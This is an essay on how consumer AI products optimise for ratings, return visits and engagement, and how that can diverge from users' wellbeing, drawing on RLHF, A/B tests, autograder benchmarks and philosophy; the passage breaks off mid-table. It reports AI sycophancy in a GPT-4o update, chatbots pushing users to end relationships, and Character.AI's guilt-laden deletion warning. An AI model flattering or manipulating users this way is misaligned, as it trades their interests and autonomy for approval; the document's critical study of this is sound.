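# Wellbeing metrics and satisfaction optimisation in consumer AI: what is measured, and who decides what counts as a good outcome

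## How a score becomes a target in consumer AI

Satisfaction optimisation means adjusting an AI product so that users rate it higher, pick its answers more often or come back to it more. Companies that run chatbots, companion apps and personal AI agents do this routinely. They collect scores meant to show how pleased a user is with an answer, a conversation or a product, and they train and select their models to raise those scores. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, over a longer span than one conversation. A product can raise satisfaction while leaving wellbeing unchanged or lowering it. The debate is about how often that happens and who may decide what the product should aim for.

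Suppose a user, Ruth, asks a chatbot after a quarrel whether she should leave her partner. The chatbot answers that the partner sounds manipulative and that she deserves better. Ruth is relieved. She clicks the thumbs-up and returns the next day for help writing the message that ends the relationship. A month later she regrets the breakup. The quarrel now looks ordinary to her, and she thinks she let a chatbot make a decision she should have made herself.

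Ruth is invented, but people do use chatbots this way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. In one cluster of long exchanges, Claude confidently called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and users ended relationships based on what it said. Even the most common severe problem, a conversation likely to distort the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

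### What each measure would record

Four measures that a company might take of Ruth give four different entries.

| Measure | When the company takes it | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Seconds after the answer | Positive |
| Return visit | The next day, week or month | Positive, since she came back the next day |
| Later regret | A month on, if someone asks her | Negative |
| Life satisfaction | Before and after, by questionnaire | Unclear: perhaps 7 out of 10 before and 5 after, with a new job and a bad winter mixed in |

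The company gets the thumbs-up and the return visit for almost nothing. Regret and life satisfaction it has to go and ask about.

There is some evidence on how users rate conversations like Ruth's. Sharma and colleagues also classified over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The rate fell well below average where the transcript showed that a user had already acted on Claude's script or adopted its moral verdict, and those transcripts often contained regret. Users who had come to believe something false still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they did not know it was false. A rating can therefore reflect regret if the user feels it before the conversation ends, but Ruth feels it a month too late.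 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which people used a chatbot to choose a product that had to meet a requirement such as 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding, and again after learning whether the product met the requirement. With a small model trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and 64% of participants regretted the purchase, measured by whether they chose to return it. With a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, the average ratings were 3.69 and 3.71, and 23% regretted the purchase. On the first rating alone, the two chatbots look the same. The experiment is narrow (a language model stood in for the human raters during training), and its participants could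 find out whether a television had 8K resolution, whereas Ruth cannot find out how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

Return visits are harder to interpret than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has defended counting them by saying that people come back to things they find useful, which is often true. Ruth may come back because the chatbot helped her, but she may also come back because she is lonely after the break-up. The log entry is the same in either case.

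A *measure* is any recorded quantity. It serves as a *proxy* when it stands in for an outcome that people care about but can't record as easily. It becomes a *target* once a company directs training, product decisions or staff to raise it. A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not get worse while the target goes up. Ruth's thumbs-up is a measure when it sits in a table of counts, a proxy when an analyst reads it as a sign that she got help, and a target when engineers train the next model to earn more thumbs-ups. A guardrail here might be the share of relationship conversations in which the model tells a user to leave the relationship after hearing one side. The company wouldn't have to reduce that share to zero, but it would refuse to release a model that raised it. The step from proxy to target is risky because a number that tracks an outcome fairly well can stop tracking it once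 a company tries to raise it.

### The score as a reward signal

A score can influence a consumer AI system at three stages, starting with training. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of the first ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps.

Engineers begin with a model that has learned only to continue text. When Lambert gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Training the model on example questions with good answers teaches it to reply.

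Next come the human choices. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks the engineers train a preference model (Lambert calls it a reward model), a second language model that reads a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. The link between picks and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, then

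P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

In answer A, the chatbot tells Ruth to leave. In answer B, it asks what she hopes would change and points out that it has heard only her side. If the preference model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives A a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, which means that 73 raters in 100 are predicted to pick A. Training starts from picks already made, and the engineers adjust the preference model until its scores make those picks as likely as possible. For each pick, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so the less expected pick changes the scores more.

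The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so the numbers rank Ruth's two answers without showing whether either was good for her. A single number per answer also forces a strict ranking. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that the formula cannot properly represent circular preferences, as when raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the gentle one to a list of questions, and the list to the blunt answer. With those limits, the fitted model is what *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) calls a useful proxy for human preferences.

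In the last step, the chatbot answers many prompts and the preference model scores the answers. An algorithm then uses the scores as a reward signal, adjusting the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting version, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective" and maximising it without restraint produces bad results.

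It matters a good deal who rates a reply and when. In the classic procedure, a hired labeller reads a question like Ruth's and never learns how things turned out. If the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, Ruth rates the reply herself, but she does so that evening, before she knows the outcome. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels collected within one session teach a model to do well on the next turn of the conversation, through agreement and face-saving language. Later outcomes are hard to use even for a company that wants them. They are rare and noisy, and somebody has to work out which of hundreds of replies caused a regret that surfaces a month later, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes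 preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

RLHF is now one stage of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert describes two others: instruction tuning (the first step above) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which takes a growing share of the computing. Companies also use feedback and examples that other AI models generate from written principles. But there is no checkable answer to whether Ruth should leave her partner, so for questions like hers the reward still has to come from somebody's preference or written principle.

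In practice, a company combines several rewards when training a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each shapes the resulting model. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreement or praise that the facts do not justify).

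### The score as a test on live users

The same update shows the second place where a score has an effect, the A/B test, in which a company gives a new model to a small share of its users and compares them with users still on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If Ruth is in the test group, her thumbs-up and her return the next day both count in favour of the new model. A test that closes within the month ends too early to record her regret.

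Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct the April 2025 test in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand and found it too eager to prolong the conversation and to flatter. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

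OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no evaluation at the release stage tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from people's impressions. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test looks good.

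### The score as a goal for staff

A score can also shape what a company's staff work towards. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time, because researchers there had cared about whether a demonstration was impressive, and some did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure. That October Turley announced a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set goals for staff, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed its goal of one billion weekly users by then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). At xAI, which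 makes the chatbot Grok, Elon Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for the Washington Post report *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

Daily active users and active seconds are cruder measures than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Ruth counts as one daily active user whether she wants a recipe or is in severe distress. A night spent going over the same thoughts about her partner adds far more active seconds than a short answer that lets her sleep.

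Goals for staff also affect how models are trained. Later in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal story on Magzter. The story reports that relying on these signals, which included one-click feedback, had significantly raised engagement on the dashboards where OpenAI tracks daily active users. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes another passage, which says that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Users liked early versions that leaned heavily on these choices better, but those versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

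### Three accounts of wellbeing

None of this shows what a good outcome for Ruth would have been. Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well, and the company would need to measure something different under each.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of suffering. A company that believed this would want to know how its users feel, at ordinary moments and over many months. It would record Ruth's relief that evening, the bad weeks after it, and whatever followed, and her thumbs-up would be one data point among hundreds. The company would still have to decide which feelings count. Anderson and colleagues mention a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy at once. The standard objection is that a chatbot that told Ruth pleasant falsehoods every night might score very well on this measure.

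On the desire-satisfaction account, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, however she feels about it. This account is closest to what companies already do, since a choice between two answers is at least some evidence of a want. But Ruth has several wants. She wanted to hear that she was right and she wanted to leave, and a month later she wishes she had stayed. Many defenders of the account count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed, so if the chatbot talked Ruth into a false picture of her partner, her wish to leave does not count. A company that followed them would ask users about regret, or about progress towards goals they had named beforehand. Sharma and colleagues similarly ask whether a user's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgments and actions fit her own values. Regret can also mislead, since Ruth may regret in a lonely month a decision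 that she is glad of after a year.

On objective-list accounts, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, usually friendship, health, knowledge and achievement. Anderson and colleagues point to related ideas in Aristotle, for whom a good life was one of virtuous activity, and in the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who ties wellbeing to achieving one's full human potential. A company using such an account would check whether Ruth still sees her friends, sleeps, and does work that means something to her. It could take a ready-made list from psychology, such as Martin Seligman's PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide that relationships belong on the list, and then whether Ruth's relationship was a good one, which is the question she brought to the chatbot.

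The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers who surveyed theories of wellbeing, finds no consensus among them but a good deal of agreement on ingredients such as supportive relationships, meaningful work and a sense of growth. It also gives a practical reason why this agreement has had little effect on products. Time on a site is easy to count, while the quality of a relationship is hard to measure from inside one app, so companies measure wellbeing less and optimise for it less.

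There are five competing views on what the company should do about Ruth. The first is that users' own ratings and choices define a good outcome, so her thumbs-up and her return are the evidence that counts. The second is that companies should optimise assistants for long-term wellbeing, even if that means losing her thumbs-up. The third is that a company should limit harm and otherwise let Ruth run her own life. The fourth is that each user should set the goal, so Ruth would tell the assistant beforehand whether she wants comfort, a challenge or a quick answer. The fifth is that public institutions should set the target, or at least limit which targets a company may pursue.

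## The view that users' own ratings and choices define a good outcome

The main reason to let users define a good outcome is that they know more about their own situation than the company that runs the chatbot. Ruth knows how the quarrel sounded, how many came before it and what she wanted from the relationship, while the company has only a few hundred words that she typed in a bad mood. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere for their good will probably get it wrong. If Ruth says an answer helped her, a product manager who disagrees needs better evidence than a theory of wellbeing, particularly since philosophers have not agreed on one.

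Defenders of this view need only believe that users make fewer mistakes about what is good for them than companies would, and that users can correct their own mistakes by leaving. Leaving is fairly easy. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 US users of generative AI and found that they use 2.6 different products on average, and that a quarter have a paid subscription. Someone who returns to one chatbot when they could use others, or pays for one when free ones exist, gives some evidence that it helps. A company that overrules its users' ratings also applies its own idea of a good life to millions of people who never agreed to it.

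The nearest thing to a company statement of this view is OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It cares more about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and it notes that less time in the product often means the product worked. It also checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to subscribe long term. If people return and pay because ChatGPT helps them, the company's interests and theirs coincide, and OpenAI can pursue revenue without harming anyone.

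In the same statement, OpenAI departs from this view when the stakes are high. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh pros and cons without giving an answer, even though some users would surely rate a straight answer higher. The statement ends with a test that relies on an outsider's judgment, which is whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update three months earlier, so it had reason to be wary of ratings given in the moment.

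No log records whether Ruth did what she came to do, so the company needs a proxy. The view is only as good as the scores the company uses to learn users' judgments.

### Ratings, and the users who never rate

The simplest score counts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Viva* (2025) describes a "satisfaction rate" for the workplace version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, based on the breakdown of these ratings over time and by group.

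Few users rate responses, though. In Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant. A company with millions of users still gets plenty of ratings at these rates, but the people who give them may differ from those who don't.

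Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's answers satisfy the user, and that annoyed users are four times as likely to click as contented ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the company sees this:

| Users | Answers | Share who click | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 9,000 | 1% | 90 thumbs-up |
| Dissatisfied | 1,000 | 4% | 40 thumbs-down |

Only 90 of the 130 ratings are positive, so the satisfaction rate comes out at 69%. In general, if s is the share of answers that satisfy, a the share of satisfied users who click and b the share of dissatisfied users who click, then

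share of positive ratings = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

A constant bias does not distort comparisons between models, because a better model still gets a higher percentage as long as a and b stay the same. But a new model can change who clicks. If a warmer, more complimentary version satisfies only 85% of users, but charms the satisfied ones enough that they click 2% of the time, the company gets 170 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The rate rises to 74% even though the number of dissatisfied users has gone up by half.

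A statistical correction called inverse propensity weighting counts each rating in inverse proportion to the chance of receiving it. In the first example, a thumbs-up would count 100 times and a thumbs-down 25 times, which gives the true totals of 9,000 and 1,000. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes earlier work that corrects satisfaction questionnaires on video feeds this way. To use this correction, the company must know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click, which requires getting answers from people who normally ignore the buttons.

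Asking users to choose between two answers avoids part of the problem, because the company doesn't wait for annoyed users to come forward. It also cancels out differences in generosity, since a user who gives everything top marks still has to pick one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that wins 55% of these comparisons scores 0.20 higher than its rival, which is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45. Hong and colleagues point out that people normally see one answer at a time, so their choices between two may not match how they react to one. The artificial setting might even help Ruth, because if she saw the cautious answer beside the blunt one, she would at least know that the chatbot could have pointed out that it had heard only her side.

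### Return visits and finished tasks

Retention can be measured without asking users to rate anything. The company takes everyone who first used the product in a given week and counts how many are active a day, a week and a month later. If 300 out of 1,000 are active after a month, the monthly retention rate is 30%. This measure includes the majority of users, who never give ratings, and it records what people do with their own time, which defenders of the view tend to trust more than what people say. Retention also falls when dissatisfied users leave for good, while their departure raises the average rating among those who remain without making anyone happier.

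Task completion is closer to what OpenAI says it wants. When an agent acts for the user, part of task completion is easy to check, since a dentist's appointment is either in the calendar or not. Microsoft's reference page on metrics for business agents includes the success rate of each tool an agent uses during a run. A successful call to a booking tool shows that the booking went through, but not that the user wanted that dentist or a Tuesday appointment.

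Most consumer conversations have no such end point, so companies infer success from the transcript. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters in April 2025 that he focuses his team on the "rate of successful sessions" in Copilot. Dastin (2025), in *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, reports that an AI model helps determine this rate by assessing the sentiment in anonymised logs. Suleyman called older measures, such as time spent, crude "proxies for quality". He said his team optimises for the rate and that it had risen dramatically in four months, but he declined to give the figure. A session therefore counts as successful partly because the user sounded pleased, which doesn't show that they finished a task, and people outside Microsoft can't check how closely sentiment matches task completion.

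### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

Autograders, language models that score conversations, are appealing because they can cover many more conversations than explicit ratings do. They can treat a user's next message, such as "perfect, thanks" or "no, that's not what I asked", as a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* found that this kind of sentiment analysis could cover about 67% of conversations in Cider Chat, against 2% for thumbs ratings. In the remaining third, the user wrote one message and left. Some of those users got what they needed and others gave up, and the method can't tell them apart.

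Microsoft has described one way to build an autograder, called SPUR. A language model first reads conversations and picks out what users wrote that shows pleasure or annoyance. It then condenses the common patterns into a rubric, a list of things to look for, and uses it to rate how satisfied users were in new conversations. Microsoft tested the ratings on conversations where users had also clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and SPUR did better than the other automatic methods. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* used a 20-question rubric and found that novices were the least satisfied users of Copilot in Bing, regardless of how expert the AI's answers were. That is useful for a company to know and would be hard to learn from a few hundred clicks.

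*WildFeedback* (2024) uses a rubric that counts thanks, praise and friendly jokes as signs of satisfaction, along with following the assistant's suggestions and sharing more personal details. Ruth would score well on nearly all of these. She thanks the chatbot, tells it more about her partner and acts on its advice, and the autograder records her compliance before anyone knows whether the advice was good. A lonely or frightened person may also disclose a great deal for reasons that have little to do with satisfaction.

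Signs of dissatisfaction are just as indirect. Hong and colleagues based their rules for detecting it on what users did around the time they clicked dislike. A user counts as dissatisfied if they repeat or rephrase a question, complain, dismiss the answer or skim it. In their 40,000 sessions, repeats came up 10,337 times and explicit complaints 199 times. The skimming rule flags a follow-up that arrives within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per unit of the answer's length. If the unit is a character, only the 30-second limit matters for answers longer than 200 characters, so the rule can wrongly flag a fast reader who has a good second question. Hong and colleagues use another language model to check the flagged cases for this sort of error.

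Asking a language model directly how satisfied a user was works badly. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), the model's direct answer was further from people's own ratings than a constant guess at the average. Asking eight narrower questions first, and adjusting for how each person rates, cut the error to about half that of the constant guess. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) found that the query and the text of a search engine's AI-written overview were not enough to predict satisfaction. A method that also reasoned about what users did next predicted it better, and also did better than fixed rules about what each action means.

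An autograder can be accurate enough for studying users but too noisy for training models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the feedback implicit in users' later messages. Using the content of that feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### How well autograders predict a user's verdict

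UXBench is the most detailed check of autograders against real clicks. Hong and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University drew 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 logged interactions with users who had opted in. In the first task, a model reads a conversation and predicts whether the user liked or disliked the last answer. Half of this task's 2,000 cases are likes, so guessing would score 50%.

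Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 26 general-purpose models, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the liked answers but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. Every model tested recognised liked answers more often than disliked ones. The difference was most extreme for DeepSeek V3, which recognised 99.7% of the liked answers and 11.6% of the disliked ones.

This bias distorts measures such as the rate of successful sessions. If the same error rates hold in ordinary use and an update cuts the share of satisfied users from 90% to 70%, a company using DeepSeek V3 as its autograder would see the rate fall from 98.6% to 96.3%, and might dismiss the drop as normal variation. With Claude Opus 4.7, it would see a fall from 84% to 74%, which is easier to notice but still half the real size. Hong and colleagues got a more balanced judge by training a model on about 17,000 rated answers from the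 same assistant. It recognised 82.1% of likes and 72.4% of dislikes.

They then used this judge to score new answers. In the second task, the 26 models replied to 4,900 prompts where the original answer had received a dislike. The judge approved 57.1% of the replies from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 44.5% of those from Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but the relation was loose (a rank correlation of 0.52 across 16 models, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85). In the third task, the models responded to 500 complaints, and none scored above 12.8%. Nearly half of the responses were mainly apologies, and fewer than 4% went straight to fixing the problem.

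This gives some support to defenders of users' ratings. A model can excel at the tests that engineers care about and still annoy ordinary people, and nobody would have noticed without user feedback. But the benchmark measures predicted clicks. The judge was trained on feedback from the small minority who click, and small differences in wording seem to affect its scores. When the researchers compared replies that the judge had scored differently, the difference was often in the opening sentence. "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" scored higher than a formal thank-you for the correction. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. DeepSeek R1's replies got 93.3% approval from a Gemini model and 39.5% from the trained judge. Human experts agreed with the trained judge 83.3% of the time, but on only 30 pairs of answers, which the researchers had chosen because the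 judge rated one good and the other bad.

UXBench treats users as interchangeable, but a short recommendation that pleases someone who wants a quick decision irritates someone who wants detailed steps. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, built an evaluator that scores each answer for one particular user. It uses a written memory of that user's past ratings, which includes their average score, the spread of their scores and their stated requirements. The memory also records what has separated a 3 (tolerable) from a 4 (satisfactory) for that user, and what has separated a 4 from a 5.

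To score a new answer, a language model reads the memory and the conversation and predicts whether the answer would pass the user's threshold for a 4. If it would, the model chooses between a 4 and a 5. If not, it picks a score from 1 to 3 based on how bad the defects are. A last step adjusts the scores to match how often the user gave each rating in the past. If she gave 3s to 10% of answers, 4s to 30% and 5s to 60%, the evaluator ranks ten new answers and gives the lowest a 3, the next three a 4 and the other six a 5. This prevents a harsh evaluator from understating a generous user's ratings. But it assumes that she is about as satisfied now as she was before, so it could hide a general decline in the assistant's quality.

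Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator on 6,474 answers that 90 people, many of them students, had rated while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. Its scores correlated with the users' own at 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the best judge that had no information about the user. A correlation of 0.36 still accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. Some of the improvement comes from knowing how generously each person rates. A crude method that copied the user's score for a similar earlier turn reached 0.33, though it was much worse at identifying the answers that left users dissatisfied.

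Wang and colleagues then had the evaluator score new models' replies at 300 points in these conversations, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest. They recommend this method only as a screening step before real users try a model, and warn against using it in place of users' feedback.

These results support Mill on one point. Language models given the full transcript often fail to identify whether a person liked an answer, and they do better when also given information about that person. If outsiders are this unreliable about Ruth's satisfaction, there is little reason to trust their guesses about her life. But the results are also a problem for the companies, because a company that optimises an autograder's score is relying on an outsider's guess about what its users think.

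### What users would accept to give AI up

Economists have a way to ask users directly and get an answer in dollars. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the yes and no answers the researchers fitted a curve:

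P(accepts $p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β ln p)))

The numbers α and β set the height and steepness of the curve. The median value, the sum at which half of users would accept, is exp(−α/β). The mean is the area from $0 to $500 under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each sum. If everyone refused anything below $50 and accepted anything above it, that area would be $50.

In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month and the median about $11. The mean is much higher because a minority values AI very highly, with 12% turning down $500. Multiplying the mean by twelve months and 115 million US users gives a consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year. For comparison, consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, with all the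 growth since March coming from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

This is probably the best evidence for the view. It covers a whole month of use, makes people weigh AI against other things they could buy, and includes those who never use the thumbs buttons. Still, the choice is hypothetical, and the typical user's $11 is much less impressive than the total. The question covers all AI tools at once, so no company could use the answers to choose between two versions of a model.

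The figure also does not separate benefit from compulsion. Regular users' median valuation is $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, which could mean that the tool helps them a lot or that they have a habit they can't break. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list "digital addiction" among the effects their total leaves out. A user who wants to quit might demand hundreds of dollars to give up access because stopping is painful, or might accept $1 and welcome the push. Neither answer would lower the surplus, because the calculation allows no values below zero, even for someone who would pay to lose access.

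### Returning to what one wants to quit

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched 14 Reddit forums for discussions of chatbot addiction up to April 2025. They screened 794 posts and comments and kept the 334 in which people reported the problem in themselves. Of these, 197 described symptoms. The most common symptom, in 109 entries, was that the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts, and 63 entries described conflict with work, study or other parts of life. In 45 entries, people had tried and failed to cut down. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and another had repeatedly deleted a ChatGPT account but still couldn't stop.

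Each of these relapses counts as a returning user in a retention figure. The product may even encourage them. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". Most of the cases the researchers could classify involved role-play (125) or a companion (86), and 13 involved endless questions and answers. So the doubt about retention is greatest for companion and role-play apps, but it applies to other uses too.

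The study can't show how common this is. The researchers searched for posts about addiction and favoured popular ones, so they found people who felt addicted and were willing to write about it. The 45 relapses are 23% of the entries that mentioned symptoms, and can't be used to estimate what share of chatbot users relapse. The three people who coded the posts came mainly from computer science, nobody examined the users, and UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* notes that AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. Some psychologists doubt that the term fits, because they see too little evidence that people's lives suffer. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which also counts failed attempts to quit among its signs of addiction, covers 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, but the larger sample doesn't make the posters more typical of chatbot users.

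The study establishes only that some people go back to a chatbot against their own judgment. A return visit therefore doesn't always mean that the user thinks the product is good for her. This conclusion rests on users' own reports, so it doesn't require an outsider's theory of wellbeing.

Defenders of this view can reply, with good reason, that it lets users decide, and that a user who writes that she wants to stop has decided. The mistake is to give the log of her visits more weight than what she wrote. A company that took the view seriously would ask a random sample of returning users whether they want to use the product more, less or about the same, and would stop counting visits from those who answer "less" as successes. It could also make accounts easy to delete and treat deletion as the clearest rating a user gives. Defenders can add that most people who return don't want to quit,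 and that a company shouldn't make a useful product worse for all of them because of a minority whose size nobody knows.

The drawback of this reply is that someone has to interpret users' choices, deciding that the wish to quit counts for more than the return at midnight, or that Ruth's regret after a month counts for more than her thumbs-up. The usual justification is that people judge better when they are calm and well informed, which is the more demanding form of the desire-satisfaction account. A company can act on that calmer judgment only if the user eventually reaches it and someone asks for it. If the chatbot has persuaded Ruth of something false about her partner and she never finds out, she will rate it as helpful both at the time and later.

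## The view that assistants should be optimised for long-term wellbeing

Users may never learn that a chatbot misled them, so some researchers want companies to rely less on what users think of an answer and more on how their lives go afterwards. Anderson and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Purdue University, make the most concrete proposal. They want every language model provider to train and test at least one mode for long-term wellbeing, which users could switch on.

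Anderson and colleagues start from the people we already trust with our problems, such as good therapists and mentors, who earn that trust because they will say something unwelcome when it helps. Preference training pushes a chatbot the other way, since it rewards whatever the rater likes at the end of the turn. They would keep it for tasks such as summaries and code, where it does little harm because the user can judge the result on the spot. They are concerned with relationships, habits, moral questions and hard decisions, where they think the answer people want often differs from the answer that serves them. They cite a trial in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice and were no better off for it.

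### Horizon, interests and role

Any training objective implies choices about the period over which outcomes count, whose outcomes count and what the assistant's job is, even if nobody at the company discusses them. Anderson and colleagues want companies to make these choices openly.

To measure long-term effects, proponents of this view would ask users later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals, and would judge whole conversations instead of single answers. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the person from accepting that the other is probably not interested. Evaluating each answer separately would not reveal this problem.

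The choice of whose interests count affects Ruth's partner, who appears in the conversation only as she describes him and cannot rate it. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints on harm to other people and on damage to shared facts. They would also compare groups of users to see which ones the assistant tends to agree with and which it challenges. If an assistant sided with men more often than with women when they discussed their partners, every user might be satisfied and no satisfaction score would reveal the difference.

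Anderson and colleagues propose three roles for an assistant, which users choose between. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the matter through with them, and a coach challenges them. When Ruth wants help with a message ending her relationship, the concierge drafts it. The collaborator first discusses what she wants the message to achieve. The coach points out that she has described only one quarrel, and asks whether the message could wait until the weekend. Today's assistants mostly act as concierges who sometimes refuse on safety grounds. Anderson and colleagues think this is why users complained both when ChatGPT flattered them and when it later turned cold.

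When the coach pushed back, it would have to give a short reason based on the evidence or on goals Ruth has stated, and she could overrule it or switch roles. It would start with a nudge and suggest outside help only when the stakes were higher. It would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. If it noticed one, it could slow down, name the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different mode.

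A company could get some of this easily by instructing an existing model to act as a coach. Anderson and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because a model trained to win approval would keep reverting to seeking approval.

### Two broader versions of the argument

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make the broader criticism that AI is trained on immediate preferences with too little attention to what repeated use does to people. They call this "alignment myopia". They review research on four facets of wellbeing, and for each they contrast a benefit that users notice at once with a harm that may build up slowly.

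| Facet | What the user gets now | What may happen over time |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Faster work, less effort | Weaker skills and critical thinking |
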